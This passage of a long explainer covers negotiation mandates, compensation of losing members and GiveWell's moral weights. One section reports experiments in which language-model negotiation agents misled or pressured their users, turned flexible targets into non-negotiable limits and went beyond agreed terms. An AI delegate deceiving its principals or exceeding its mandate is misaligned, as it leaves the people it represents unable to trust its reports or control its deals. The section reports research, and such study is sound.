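| Every member must accept | 9 | No deal | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A majority must accept | 2 | 4 | +300 | +200 | −500 |
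| Range-scaled utilities | 2.21 | 4.1 | +310 | +210 | −490 |

Unanimity protects Chen, but Ana and Ben lose a deal worth more than 500 credits to them. The other two floors are close together only by coincidence. If Ana's rate were 0.1 instead of 1, the majority floor would still be 2, because it depends only on Ben's rate, but the range-scaled floor would drop to 1.23.

Both of these floors also allow sales below 4 for 1, the price at which the members' gains and losses in credits cancel out. A group that wanted to avoid a net loss would set its floor at 4 for 1.

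### Why a minimum for each value works badly

Members may find it more natural to set a separate minimum for each value, such as "get at least 300 units of settlement and give up at most 100 units of reserve". This can reject the best packages:

| Package | Rate | Separate minimums | Net worth at a group rate of 2.21 (units of settlement) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 settlement for 100 reserve | 3.0 | Accept | +79 |
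| 280 settlement for 50 reserve | 5.6 | Reject | +170 |
| 700 settlement for 120 reserve | 5.8 | Reject | +435 |

With a floor and a quantity limit, the delegate could accept either of the first two packages and would ask members about the last.

Separate minimums are even worse if whoever cares most about each value sets its minimum. Putnam (1988), in *Diplomacy and domestic politics*, observes that the group with the greatest interest in an issue usually takes the most extreme position on it. In the Law of the Sea negotiations, the US Defense Department cared most about sea lanes and the Interior Department about seabed mining. If each had set the American position on its own issue, other countries would almost certainly have rejected the package. Similarly, if Chen set the limit on reserves and Ana set the minimum for settlements, the delegate might have nothing to offer.

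### How much freedom to give

Delegates learn things during negotiations that members don't know, which is a reason to give them some freedom. But their goals may differ from the members'. Economists have studied this trade-off since Bengt Holmström's work in 1977. In the standard model, members can't tie the delegate's pay to its decisions, so they can only restrict its choices.

Suppose the best amount of reserve to sell is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 units, and only the delegate will learn what it is. The delegate likes big deals and always wants to sell 20 units more than that. The members' loss is the square of the difference between the amount sold and the best amount.

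| What the delegate may sell | Average loss if it wants to sell 20 too many | Average loss if it wants to sell 40 too many |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 50 units | 833 | 833 |
| Anything up to the best cap | 293 (cap of 80) | 747 (cap of 60) |
| Any amount | 400 | 1,600 |

The best cap equals the average of the best amounts in the cases where the cap restricts the delegate. A delegate that wants to sell 20 units too many reaches a cap of 80 whenever the best amount is 60 or more, and the average of 60 to 100 is 80. In this example, the best cap is 100 minus the delegate's bias until the bias reaches 50, at which point the delegate should have no choice at all. Once the bias exceeds about 29 units, giving the delegate complete freedom is worse than giving it none. Similarly, if the delegate is too eager to close, members should set a price floor and let the delegate choose any price above it.

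According to *Benefiting from Bias* (Ball and Gao, 2023), Holmström proved that an interval, meaning everything between two limits, is the best set of choices under assumptions like these. *Optimal delegation* (Alonso and Matouschek, 2008) gives more general conditions, which hold when the delegate's preferences are close enough to the members'. In other cases, a short list of options may work better. *Generalized Delegation* (Amador, Bagwell and Carpizo, 2025) gives the example of hospitals that make volunteers choose from fixed shifts.

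An interval can also be the wrong choice if the delegate has to work to learn the facts. In the example, a delegate with a bias of 20 that investigated nothing would sell 70 units, 20 more than the average best amount. Ball and Gao show that if the bias is small, members should exclude this default choice and the amounts near it, so that the delegate has more reason to investigate. At some levels of required effort, members do better with a slightly biased delegate than with an unbiased one, because they can forbid the delegate's default choice without forbidding their own.

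These models assume that whoever writes the mandate has settled preferences. A delegate that follows a group rate of 2.21 is too reluctant to sell in Ana's view and too eager in Chen's. The members therefore have to agree on a rate before they can say which way a delegate is biased.

### Narrow ranges and failed deals

Members may also keep the right to approve the final deal. Putnam calls this a two-level game, because negotiators bargain with each other at one table and with their own side at another. He calls the agreements a side would approve its "win-set", and a deal is possible only if the two sides' win-sets overlap.

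A smaller win-set can help a negotiator by making it harder for them to back down. During talks on the Panama Canal, the US Secretary of State repeatedly warned the Panamanians that at least 67 senators would have to accept the treaty. But if a side keeps narrowing its win-set, the overlap eventually disappears. In the running example, this happens when the floor passes the outsider's limit of 6.

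A negotiator with a small win-set is also more likely to promise something and then fail to get it approved. In the Kennedy Round of trade talks, American negotiators agreed to abolish a customs rule called the American Selling Price, but Congress refused. A 1974 law then guaranteed that Congress would vote on the next agreement as a whole, which reassured other countries that Congress wouldn't rewrite the terms. Putnam argues that without such reassurance, the other side will demand more generous terms to make up for the risk.

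Ideally, the other side believes that members will approve the proposed deal but would reject one slightly worse for them. Before the 1978 Bonn summit, Jimmy Carter convinced the German chancellor, Helmut Schmidt, that he couldn't end controls on US oil prices immediately but could do so by 1981.

Giving a negotiator one fixed goal can be a mistake even when a majority supports that goal. Suppose 45 percent of members would accept only deal A, and another 45 percent would accept only deal B. The remaining 10 percent like B best but prefer A to no deal. In a vote, each deal would beat no deal by 55 to 45, and B would beat A by the same margin, so the members might order their negotiator to get B. If the other side would agree only to A, they would miss a deal that most of them preferred to no deal. A range that includes both deals avoids this.

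### Voting rules and the group's share

In *Group bargaining*, Sethi and Yoo (2024) model two groups that divide a fixed gain and must each ratify the result. A group that needs a larger majority to ratify gets a larger total share, which is spread more equally among its members.

The University of Utah's *Rules for effective intergroup bargaining* explains why, using US treaties as an example. If a simple majority of senators could approve a treaty, Canada could offer one that suited only 26 of the 50 states. Because approval takes two thirds, Canada has to satisfy 34. The higher threshold makes it harder to play states off against each other.

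Letting a subgroup shape the proposals has the opposite effect. The other members know they can't steer the deal toward their own interests, so they accept less, and the group's total share falls. In 1944, a Senate committee with a Texan chairman handled much of the negotiation of a water treaty with Mexico. The United States gained a larger share of the Rio Grande, which only Texas could use, and gave Mexico more of the Colorado River, which mostly supplied farmers in California.

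If Ana and Ben ran the talks and could approve a deal by majority vote, the outsider could likewise ignore Chen. In the model, the two sides can divide the gains in any way they like, so some deal will always satisfy everyone. But when every member gets the same reserves and settlements, no deal the outsider can offer will satisfy Chen. Requiring unanimity then ends the talks instead of getting the group better terms, unless credits are also transferred.

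### When bargaining together gets people less

The discussion so far assumes that Ana, Ben and Chen should bargain together. In some situations, though, people get less by bargaining together than by bargaining separately, which is known as the joint-bargaining paradox.

Suppose three people can share 120 credits if they all agree on a split, and get nothing otherwise. If they bargain separately and have equal power, each gets 40. If two of them appoint a joint delegate, there are only two bargainers, who get 60 each. The pair split their 60, so each gets 30 instead of 40.

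Chae and Heidhues proposed a solution in 2004 that produces this result. As Bergantiños, Casas-Méndez and colleagues (2007), in *A solution for bargaining problems with coalition structure*, describe it, the solution is a version of Nash's product. It raises each person's gain to the power of 1 divided by the size of their group. If x is the gain of the person bargaining alone, and y and z are the pair's gains, the parties choose the split that maximizes

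x × y^(1/2) × z^(1/2)

With 120 credits, this gives 60, 30 and 30. Without the exponents, it gives 40 each, because a group of identical people then counts as one person, however many members it has.

Chae and Moulin (2004), in *Bargaining among Groups*, describe a broader family of solutions, in which a group of c members has bargaining power proportional to c^α. The choice of α determines whether joining forces pays:

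| α | Pair's total | Each member of the pair | Person bargaining alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 30 | 60 |
| 0.5 | 70 | 35 | 50 |
| 1 | 80 | 40 | 40 |
| 2 | 96 | 48 | 24 |

The theory allows any α of zero or more, so whether a real group gains by merging depends on how much its size matters to the other side. In Sethi and Yoo's 2024 model, a group's total share doesn't depend on its size, as when α is 0. In an earlier version (Sethi and Yoo, 2020), smaller groups got more. These results seem too sensitive to the model's details to settle the question.

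The paradox also assumes that everyone must consent. If the outsider could buy reserves from any one of several owners, the owners could gain by joining together, because they would stop undercutting each other. Ana, Ben and Chen own their reserves jointly, so they can't bargain separately. The paradox matters more for groups deciding whether to merge their delegations.

### Experiments with AI delegates

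In *Choose Your Agent*, Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026) tested how people use AI help in bargaining. In groups of three, 243 people traded colored chips that were worth different amounts to each player. Every group played three games, each with a different kind of help from the same language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. An "advisor" suggested moves, a "coach" commented on the player's own plan, and a "delegate" made the move itself, which the player could not veto. Players could also ignore the AI on any turn.

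| Kind of help | Change in the group's share of the largest possible gain | Proposals made with AI help | Players who would choose it again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advisor | +0.6 points | 55% | 44% |
| Coach | +2.6 points | 43% | 15% |
| Delegate | +8.4 points | 49% | 19% |

In an earlier experiment, groups without AI achieved about 54 percent of the largest possible gain. Only the delegate's improvement was statistically significant, and it was no longer significant after a correction for testing three kinds of help (p = 0.10).

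Zhu and colleagues think the delegate did best because people weakened the AI's proposals when they could. Players changed 29 percent of the offers they requested from the advisor, and about half of those changes made the trade smaller. But the model also took about 11 seconds of each 60-second turn to respond, leaving players less time to consider its advice. Each player's delegate worked for that player alone, so the game had no group mandate.

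The researchers suggest a "veto window", in which the AI prepares a deal and completes it unless the user objects in time. A group could combine this with a range. The delegate would close deals at or above the target immediately, and hold deals between the floor and the target for a day so that members could object.

Keeping members involved can also change how an AI delegate behaves. Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, ran 11,200 negotiations using eight language models and seven games. In some negotiations, the AI agent had only a written description of its user's preferences, much like a mandate. In others, it could consult the user, played by another language model, and needed the user's consent to close a deal.

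Agents with a user present earned 13.7 percent more on average. A user who answered only at the start produced about half of this gain, and one who always replied something like "I'll leave it to you" produced none. The gains came mostly from games about a single price or sum of money. Having a user made no clear difference to earnings in the two games about dividing several kinds of goods, which are more like trading reserves for settlements.

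Agents with a user present also behaved worse:

| Behavior | Without a user | With a user |
|---|---|---|
| Presented a flexible preference as a fixed limit | 2.9% | 17.4% |
| Misled or wrongly pressured the other side, or went beyond the agreed terms | 2.6% | 5.5% |
| Misled or wrongly pressured the user | Not possible | 14.3% |

In one negotiation, the user described a figure as "a strong target, not a hard minimum", and the agent told the other side that it was non-negotiable. This behavior was almost unrelated to earnings, so a group couldn't detect it by checking whether it got a good price. Claude Haiku 4.5 misled or wrongly pressured its user in 50 percent of games, compared with 1.6 percent for GPT-5.6 Terra.

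Real users might affect agents differently than simulated users do. Still, members who approve deals should be able to read the delegate's messages to the outsider rather than rely on its summary. The mandate should also specify whether the delegate may present the target as a limit.

### Keeping the floor secret

An outsider can exploit a range mandate if it learns the floor. Suppose the floor is 2.21. An outsider that knows this can offer 2.3, instead of giving about 4.1, and expect the delegate to accept. On 100 units of reserve, the group would get 180 fewer units of settlement. Ben's gain would shrink from 210 credits to 30, and Chen's loss would grow from 490 to 670. Putnam makes the general point that the more a negotiator seems able to concede, the more the other side will demand.

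Neither of the AI experiments measured how often delegates reveal a floor, but a delegate can reveal its floor without stating it. If it accepts every offer above the floor, an outsider can find the floor by starting low and raising the offer in small steps until the delegate agrees. The delegate should therefore bargain toward the target and sometimes turn down offers it is allowed to accept.

Members can also withhold their true floor from the delegate. They might tell it to accept 4 or more and to bring them any final offer below that, even though they would go down to 2.21. The delegate then can't leak the true floor, but asking members takes time and may show the outsider that there is room to move.

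Having separate software check each proposed deal against the secret floor is quicker, but the answers also reveal information about the floor. If the outsider knows only that the floor is between 0 and 6, each yes or no can halve the remaining range, so five answers can narrow it to within 0.2. The group would need to limit the number of checks and keep the outsider from triggering them at will.

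The delegate can also keep too much secret. Putnam points out that negotiators need fairly accurate information about each side's preferences to find new packages that benefit both. The delegate can share some of this information without revealing the floor. For example, it could tell the outsider which parts of the reserve members would give up first, but not how little they would accept in return.

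## Compensating members who lose from an accepted deal

When the delegate closes a deal that hurts some members, the group has to decide what the others owe them. In 1939, the economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed a test for policies that have both winners and losers. A policy passes if the winners could cover the losers' losses and still be better off. The outsider's offer of 5 for 1 passes because the winners would have 300 credits left after covering the losses.

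A deal passes the test if the winners could compensate the losers, even if they never do. Kaldor's example was Britain's repeal of the Corn Laws in 1846, which helped people who bought bread but hurt landowners. Feldman explains in *Kaldor-Hicks compensation* that Kaldor thought economists only had to show that the rest of the country could afford to compensate the landowners, and that whether it should was a political question. In *The Foundations of Welfare Economics* (1939), Hicks admitted that reformers had usually paid nothing, and that economic progress had therefore "accumulated a roll of victims". Chen ends up 400 credits worse off unless Ana and Ben actually compensate him, in which case nobody loses and all three members have a reason to agree.

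### When the winners can't cover the loss

A lower offer can win a vote and still fail the compensation test.

| | 500 settlement for 100 reserve | 300 settlement for 100 reserve |
|---|---|---|
| Ana (credits) | +400 | +200 |
| Ben (credits) | +300 | +100 |
| Chen (credits) | −400 | −600 |
| Total | +300 | −300 |
| Majority vote | Accept | Accept |
| Group rate of 2.21 | Accept | Accept |
| Compensation test | Accept | Reject |

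The group rate of 2.21 gives a different result from the compensation test because it comes from scaled utilities instead of credits. Range normalization divides Ana's gains by 200, Ben's by 300 and Chen's by 1,000. The lower offer is then worth 1 point to Ana, 0.33 to Ben and −0.6 to Chen, for a total of 0.73.

On this scale, a credit counts five times as much for Ana as for Chen, so every credit she pays him lowers the group's total. A group that took the scale literally would never ask her to compensate him. But members may have chosen it only to give everyone equal influence over the rate, without believing that credits do Ana more good. In that case, they can use the scale to set the rate and still compensate Chen. If they promise to cover his losses in full, they should raise the delegate's floor from 2.21 to the break-even price of 4.

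Hicks didn't think winners should always compensate losers. He saw some merit in the view that losers should have allowed for the risk, especially when a new invention caused the loss. But he wanted economists to consider each reform together with a compensation plan, and to count the plan's costs. In the running example, arranging the payment must cost less than the 300 credits left over. A group might also skip compensation if different members lost each time, but Chen loses from every sale of reserves below 9 for 1, so his losses won't even out.

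### How the test can approve a change and its reversal

In 1941, Tibor Scitovsky showed that the compensation test can contradict itself. Suppose Adam values an apple at 2 points and a loaf at 1, while Eve values a loaf at 2 and an apple at 1. They can choose between two plans:

| | Adam gets | Eve gets | Adam's points | Eve's points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orchard (10 apples, 4 loaves) | 5 apples | 5 apples, 4 loaves | 10 | 13 |
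| Bakery (4 apples, 10 loaves) | 4 apples, 5 loaves | 5 loaves | 13 | 10 |

Switching from the orchard to the bakery passes the test because Adam could give Eve 2 of his loaves, which would leave him with 11 points and her with 14, making both better off than under the orchard plan. But switching back also passes, because Eve could then give Adam 2 apples, leaving her with 11 points and him with 14.

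The contradiction disappears if Adam actually hands over the loaves. He then has 11 points and Eve has 14, and no division of the orchard's food could give them both that much. Scitovsky's solution was to approve a change only if it passes the test and its reversal fails. Paul Samuelson objected that the result still depends on how people happen to divide the goods. He wanted a plan to win only if it does better under every possible division, and neither the orchard nor the bakery does.

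Economists often add up gains and losses in money, which causes a further problem that Robin Boadway discovered in 1974. Suppose there are always 10 apples and 10 loaves. Adam starts with 5 apples, and Eve has the other 5 apples and all the loaves. A new policy leaves Eve with only 5 loaves and gives Adam everything else. Apples now cost 2 credits and loaves cost 1. Adam could give up 15 credits and be as well off as before, while Eve would need only 7.5 credits to make up for her loss. Adam's gain is 7.5 credits larger than Eve's loss, but to be compensated at these prices, Eve would have to buy enough loaves to own 12.5, and only 10 exist.

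If the government reverses the policy and the two prices swap, the same calculation again gives a surplus of 7.5 credits. Feldman cites a proof by Blackorby and Donaldson that when an economy moves from one efficient arrangement to another, the sum of these money gains is never negative and usually positive. Judging policies by this sum therefore tends to favor both a change and its reversal.

Adding up money gains is safe in some cases, such as when relative prices stay the same. It works in the running example because each member always values a unit of settlement at one credit, so reversing the sale would lose exactly the 300 credits that the sale gained. If a sale is large enough to change members' exchange rates, the two amounts could differ. Before a large sale, the delegate should therefore also calculate whether the group would want to undo it afterward.

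### Four forms of compensation

Credits are the simplest form of compensation, if Ana and Ben have enough and Chen will accept them. Paying Chen 400 only covers his loss. If Ana pays him 300 and Ben pays him 200, all three end up 100 credits ahead. But Chen has a reason to exaggerate his loss, because he could claim almost 700 before the others would prefer to drop the deal. Vickrey–Clarke–Groves payments avoid this problem only because the money leaves the group.

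The group can discourage inflated claims by recording members' rates early and using them for purchases as well as sales. Suppose Chen says that his rate is 99. Buying 10 units of reserve for 300 units of settlement would then pass the compensation test, and Chen would owe Ana and Ben 570 credits for a purchase that he secretly thinks gives up far too much settlement.

Ana and Ben could instead give way on another issue. In the road deal, they could accept 200 units of settlement with no loss of reserve, instead of 400 units for 40 of reserve. That would be worth 160 credits to Chen, but Ana and Ben would lose 280, so they would do better to pay him in credits. Concessions work best on issues that matter much more to the loser than to the winners. Both sides may misstate their interests, since Chen gets more if he understates a concession's value to him, and Ana and Ben give less if they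 overstate their loss.

If Ana and Ben have no credits now, they can guarantee Chen a share of later deals instead. If there is only an even chance of another profitable deal, they would have to promise him 800 credits from it to match 400 today. Members also need a way to enforce the promise and an agreed method for calculating what the later deal earned. Otherwise, Ana and Ben could understate their profits, and Chen could add losses from every minor decision to his claim.

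The group could also give Chen more say in later decisions. If it averages members' rates, increasing Chen's weight from a third to a half raises the group rate from 4 to 5.25, which is high enough that the group would reject a repeat of the current offer. This costs no credits, but it helps Chen only if the group will make more decisions that he cares about. It also encourages members to complain about small losses to gain influence over bigger decisions. And changing weights can lead the group to reverse its own deals at a loss.

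### Side payments and reluctant representatives

Compensation can also affect whom people choose to represent them. Suppose Ana, Ben and Chen each speak for a town, and they use credits to divide the 300 credits of gains equally, so Ana's town gains 100. If her town replaces her with someone who values the sale at 370 credits instead of 400, the total gain appears to be 270, and the new representative insists on a gain of 90. The town really gains 120, because its representative undervalues the sale by 30. If all three towns choose representatives who undervalue the sale by more than 100 credits each, the total gain appears negative and the sale fails.

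Harstad (2008), in *Do Side Payments Help?*, argues that side payments may be necessary to persuade a party that would otherwise refuse to take part, but that they also lead each party to pick a more reluctant delegate, so too few projects go ahead. Harstad finds that side payments do more harm than good if the parties have similar preferences and the project's value is typically high but uncertain. In another paper, Harstad points out that parties have some reason to avoid picking an overly reluctant delegate, who may block a project that they want.

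Adding parties doesn't solve the problem. According to an earlier version, *Do side payments help?* (2007), talks among many parties may stall without side payments, but parties also choose their delegates more strategically when there are more of them, which reduces cooperation with or without payments. Payments seem more likely to help Ana, Ben and Chen, because there are only three of them, their preferences differ greatly, and Chen would refuse the sale without compensation. Members would also gain less from sending a tough representative if payments were calculated from rates they had recorded earlier.

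### What happened to American workers who lost from trade

The United States has tried to compensate people who lose from a policy that benefits the country as a whole. In 1962, Congress paired new powers to cut tariffs with Trade Adjustment Assistance, which offered income support and retraining to workers who lost their jobs because of imports. Leibenluft (2026), in *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers*, reports that officials approved none of the 26 applications filed in the first six years. Workers had to show that imports resulting from trade agreements were the major cause of their job loss. Such a strict test prevents false claims, but it can also exclude people with real losses.

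Congress loosened the rules in 1974, and 1.3 million workers qualified between 1975 and 1981. But the approval rate fell from 81 percent in 1980 to below 15 percent in the next two years, after the Reagan administration took a stricter approach. Economists estimate that competition from China eliminated as many as 2 million American jobs in the early to mid-2000s, but the program covered only about 130,000 workers a year from 2004 to 2006. A separate program for communities that lost jobs because of the North American Free Trade Agreement received less than $45 million in total and took over three years to start paying out.

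Many eligible workers didn't use the main program either. D'Amico and Schochet (2012) found in *The Evaluation of the Trade Adjustment Assistance Program* that only about half of eligible workers received a significant benefit. Over four years, participants had lower total incomes than similar unemployed workers, even after counting the program's payments. That comparison may be unfair to the program, because many participants spent a long time in training and then looked for work during a severe recession.

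*Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?* (2022) used a better comparison. Some government investigators approved many more applications than others, and workers were assigned to them almost at random. Workers whose applications succeeded earned $50,000 more over ten years, though by the end of that period they no longer earned more per year. The program seems to have helped many of the people it reached, but it did not reach most of those who lost.

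Leibenluft also describes evidence that compensation reduces opposition only when people receive it. Yotam Margalit found that in the 2004 election, job losses from foreign competition cost the president's party more votes where officials had rejected a larger share of applications for compensation. Sung Eun Kim and Krzysztof Pelc found that counties with more successful applications were less likely to ask for protection from imports, while rejected applications had no such effect. Other differences between places may explain some of these results. Unions came to call the program "burial insurance" because they wanted to save jobs rather than have workers paid for losing them.

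The program's authority to approve new workers lapsed in July 2022, and the U.S. Department of Labor stopped accepting applications. By December 2024, 995 applications covering 150,058 workers were waiting, according to *Trade Adjustment Assistance for Workers (TAA) Program Impacts of Program Termination* (2024). A bill to renew the program went to a House committee in March 2026 (LegiScan, *Trade Adjustment Assistance Modernization Act*, 2026). Chen could face a similar problem if Ana and Ben promise to pay him after the sale, because by then he will have nothing left to bargain with. The mandate could forbid the delegate from signing until Ana and Ben have put the credits into an account that pays Chen automatically.

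Even a guaranteed payment may not satisfy the loser. *Side-Payments and the Cost of Conflict* describes laboratory experiments in which one person could pay another to avoid a costly conflict. In theory, proposers should offer nothing if they can break their promises, and responders should accept binding offers that mostly benefit the proposer. Binding offers did reduce conflict, but responders rejected 30 percent of them, and proposers were more generous than the theory predicted. Chen might likewise reject 401 credits, which would leave Chen 1 ahead and Ana and Ben 299 ahead between them, but accept 500, which would leave each member 100 ahead.

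### When the member has lost a moral value

If Chen thinks selling reserves is wrong, he may refuse any credits, and offering him credits could make him angrier. If no payment could make up for his loss, every sale fails the compensation test, which gives him a veto.

Chen might still accept repair, such as restoring wetlands elsewhere. If his rate really is 9, a restored unit is worth 9 credits to him and 3 to Ana and Ben together. Restoring about 44 units would make up for his loss of 400 credits, and Ana and Ben would prefer this to paying him if it cost less than 12 credits a unit. Chen might instead refuse to name a rate but accept the sale if the group replaced all 100 units. Ana and Ben could then pay up to 10 credits a unit without losing, because they each gain 500 credits from the new settlements.

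These figures assume that a restored wetland is as good as the old one. New wetlands may take decades to support the same species, and some may never. Chen may also care about that particular place, or object to the sale itself, in which case new land elsewhere wouldn't repair his loss. The group should ask him what would count as repair before the delegate signs, while it can still change the deal.

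If Chen refuses all compensation, the group may still decide to sell, but it shouldn't treat the matter as settled just because it offered him credits. His refusal also saves Ana and Ben the 400 credits, which gives them a reason to offer compensation in a form they know he will reject. They could remove that incentive by committing to spend the credits on protecting other reserves if he turns them down.

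## How GiveWell set its rate between saving lives and raising incomes

GiveWell, which recommends charities to donors, has to compare programs that prevent deaths with programs that raise poor people's incomes. Its staff, its donors and the people its grants help disagree about this trade-off, and it has published how it turned their views into a single exchange rate. The rate helps determine where GiveWell directs money, and GiveWell (2026) reports directing $427 million to programs in its 2025 reporting year. *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2027–2028* (Reid 2026) reports that two funders, Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures, have committed $4.5 billion for 2026 through 2028.

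GiveWell calls its rates "moral weights". The unit is the value of doubling one person's consumption (the goods and services they use) for a year. A weight of 100 for preventing a death means that GiveWell values preventing one death as much as doubling 100 people's consumption for a year.

### Staff members' own answers

In 2008, GiveWell preferred to leave such judgments to donors. By 2017, it was asking all its staff for their own weights (GiveWell 2025). Some staff thought about life expectancy or the grief a death causes, while others consulted philosophers or looked at the figures governments use.

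GiveWell estimated each program's cost-effectiveness with every staff member's weights in turn, then used the median estimate (GiveWell, 2020). This can give a different result from using the median weights. Suppose one person gives preventing a child's death a weight of 10 and preventing an adult's death a weight of 100, a second person reverses those weights, and a third gives each a weight of 50. A program that prevents one of each scores 110, 110 and 100, so its median score is 110. With the median weights, which are both 50, it scores 100.

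By August 2019, the median weights were about 47 for saving a child under five and 85 for saving anyone older. GiveWell had doubts about them because its staff knew little about the lives of the people its grants helped, and because the weights could swing when staff joined or left. Some staff had also thought much harder than others about their answers, but all answers counted equally.

### Asking people in Kenya and Ghana

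GiveWell therefore paid IDinsight, a research organization, to survey people similar to those its grants help. Surveyors interviewed 1,820 people from poor households between May and September 2019 (Redfern, Li and colleagues, 2024, *Lessons from Applying Value of Statistical Life and Alternate Methods*). The respondents consumed, on average, less than a dollar's worth of goods and services a day, before adjusting for local prices.

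For some questions, surveyors described a disease that would kill 20 in 1,000 people over ten years and asked how much of their own money respondents would pay for a medicine or vaccine that would cut the risk to 15 in 1,000. According to GiveWell's *Research on Moral Weights* (2019), respondents would pay an average of about $204 to protect a child under five. It takes 200 such reductions to prevent one expected death, so this implies a value of about $40,800 per life. IDinsight divided that by $286, its estimate of the cost of doubling a poor person's consumption for a year, and got a weight of 143.

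In other questions, respondents chose between two programs for their community. One program might save six young children and give $1,000 each to five families, while the other would save five children and give $1,000 each to ten families. If respondents kept choosing to save the extra child, surveyors raised the number of cash transfers, eventually to 10,000, or $10 million in total. Even then, 38 percent chose to save the child. Another 8 percent always chose the cash, and 54 percent switched at some point.

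| Source of the weights | Child under five | Older person |
|---|---|---|
| GiveWell staff, August 2019 | 47 | 85 |
| Survey, respondents' own money | 143 | 118 |
| Survey, choices for the community | 318 | 167 |

Respondents thus valued saving a life more highly than staff did, relative to raising incomes, and put young children first where staff had put them last. But the figure of 318 hides a large difference between the two countries:

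| Choices for the community | Never switched to cash | Cash transfers of $1,000 worth one child's life | Equivalent weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kenya | 23.8% | 14.5 | 51 |
| Ghana | 52.1% | 200.9 | 702 |
| Both | 37.8% | 91.1 | 318 |

Kenya's figure is close to the staff's 47, and Ghana's is about 14 times as high. Neither is reliable, because each has a standard error several times larger than the estimate. The order also reverses in the questions about respondents' own money, where Kenyans valued a young child's life about 1.6 times as highly as Ghanaians did. The gap in the table may therefore reflect how people in each country reacted to the question more than how much they value children's lives.

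Redfern and colleagues fitted one logit model to everyone's answers, which assumes that all respondents have the same preferences. They used only each person's first three choices, which never offered more than 105 cash transfers, so the model treats someone who would switch at 1,000 transfers the same as someone who would never switch. This kept refusals from making the estimate infinite, but the estimate also can't show how strongly the refusers felt.

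### From the survey to a weight of 100

Happier Lives Institute's *Estimating moral weights* (2020) gives the survey's overall estimate for a young child as 230, midway between 143 and 318. In November 2019, GiveWell adopted a provisional weight of 100 for a death at any age. It cited the survey and separate arguments for giving health more weight, and said it used round numbers to show how imprecise the weights were.

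For young children, GiveWell set the new weight 29 percent of the way from the staff's figure of 47 to the survey's 230. A simple average of the two would have been 139. Averaging them as deaths prevented per unit of consumption, then converting back, would have given 78. The choice of average therefore matters here, as it does for Ana, Ben and Chen.

GiveWell didn't rely on the survey alone, partly because the questions were difficult. Only 34 percent of respondents knew without help that 1 in 100 is a bigger risk than 2 in 1,000. Respondents may also have wanted to appear caring. GiveWell tested other plausible weights and found that they wouldn't have changed its planned grants much in the near term.

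### What the donors decided

In 2020, GiveWell asked about 70 of its largest donors whom they would rather save at different ages. It then combined three sources:

- 60 percent of the weight went to the donors' answers.
- 30 percent went to years of life lost, a standard health measure that counts how many more years a person could have expected to live. GiveWell used this partly as a stand-in for the IDinsight survey, whose results by age were too erratic to use directly. For instance, respondents seemed to value seven- and eight-year-olds far more than children of six or nine.
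- 10 percent went to the 2018 weights of one GiveWell researcher, James Snowden, whose views were close to the staff median.

This mix determined only how deaths at different ages compare with one another. GiveWell never asked the donors about income. It kept its overall rate between lives and incomes from 2019 by scaling the results so that the weights for malaria deaths under and over the age of five averaged 100.

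This explains why GiveWell's published figures seem to disagree. All of them use the same unit, but they measure different things:

| Weight | What it values | When GiveWell set it |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | Preventing any death | November 2019 |
| 116.9 and 83.1 | Preventing a malaria death under five, and at five or older | 2020 |
| 116 and 73 | The same, with newer data on the ages at which people die of malaria | 2021, still current in 2025 |
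| 134 | Saving a five-year-old | 2020, still current in 2025 |

The figure of 134 is the peak of an age curve that rises from 84 for newborns, then falls to 86 at age forty and 12 after eighty. The weight for malaria deaths under five is lower than 134 because it averages over younger children. The peak doesn't mean that GiveWell has raised the value of a life by a third since 2019. In July 2025, GiveWell's *Apples, Oranges, and Outcomes* still described 100 to 1 as the basic ratio behind its weights.

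### The 2025 studies

In January 2025, GiveWell gave IDinsight $299,083 to review research on the choices people actually make and to test better survey methods. According to GiveWell's *IDinsight — Updated Beneficiary Preference Research and Pilots (2025)*, one worry was how much the result depended on people who never switched to cash. GiveWell estimated a 70 percent chance that it would fund a larger survey afterward, but only a 15 percent chance that such a survey would change its rate of 116 to 1 by more than half.

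IDinsight began with interviews in Homa Bay, Kenya, in March, then ran larger pilots in Machakos, Kenya, and Bahraich, India, in May and June. GiveWell had planned for about 100 participants in each larger pilot. IDinsight's *Advancing the measurement of beneficiary preferences through updated methods* describes several attempts to get more considered answers. Surveyors asked participants to explain the questions back to them, gave them time to think, and warned them that people's hypothetical choices can differ from their real ones. They also tried a "Bayesian truth serum", which asks people to predict others' answers and rewards answers that are more common than people predicted.

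None of this made the answers more consistent than in 2019. About a quarter of the Kenyan participants still said that no number of cash transfers could outweigh saving one more child, much as in the first survey. Many participants also refused to trade anemia treatment for cash, and nearly all refused when the cash program left a young woman without access to family planning. IDinsight advised GiveWell to keep the 2019 questions about what people would pay.

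These results make it less likely that people refused mainly because they misunderstood the questions. If they had, better explanations should have reduced the number of refusals. IDinsight's *Measuring people's preferences as a case study in shifting power* also reports that many participants explained their refusals by moral rules. But the pilots were small, and people can understand a question and still give the answer that makes them look good.

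### What GiveWell changed by late 2026

GiveWell doesn't appear to have changed its published weights since the pilots. IDinsight says GiveWell is preparing to collect more data on these preferences. GiveWell's *Survey Delivery Units* (2026) describes contracts with IDinsight and another research organization for $6 million to $20 million of survey work over three years, but doesn't announce a new preference survey or new weights.

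GiveWell did change how it uses the weights. On GiveWell's podcast in June 2025, Julie Faller, who oversees several of its research teams, said that people she respects often suggest that GiveWell undervalues income, so it had decided to accept a lower cost-effectiveness score for grants that raise incomes. The new bar was roughly right for a donor who gives extra consumption twice its standard weight. GiveWell recorded the episode as the pilots were ending, and attributed the decision to uncertainty about the weights rather than to new findings.

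The change can matter a great deal for a particular grant. In an example from GiveWell, a life-saving program does 10 times as much good per dollar as giving cash, and an income program does 6 times as much. Doubling the value placed on consumption raises both scores to 12. The life-saving program's score rises because children who avoid serious illness tend to earn more later.

### Whose preferences counted

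GiveWell included staff because they understood the question best, people in poverty because they knew best what would help them, and donors because they were quick to survey, could distinguish newborns from one-year-olds, and would want to know how GiveWell was spending their money. GiveWell also chose how much weight to give each group, partly by looking at the answers. On the question of age, it gave donors 60 percent of the weight, mainly because it found their age curve the most plausible. That is a reasonable way to reach a best guess, but it lets whoever combines the answers favor the ones they already agree with.

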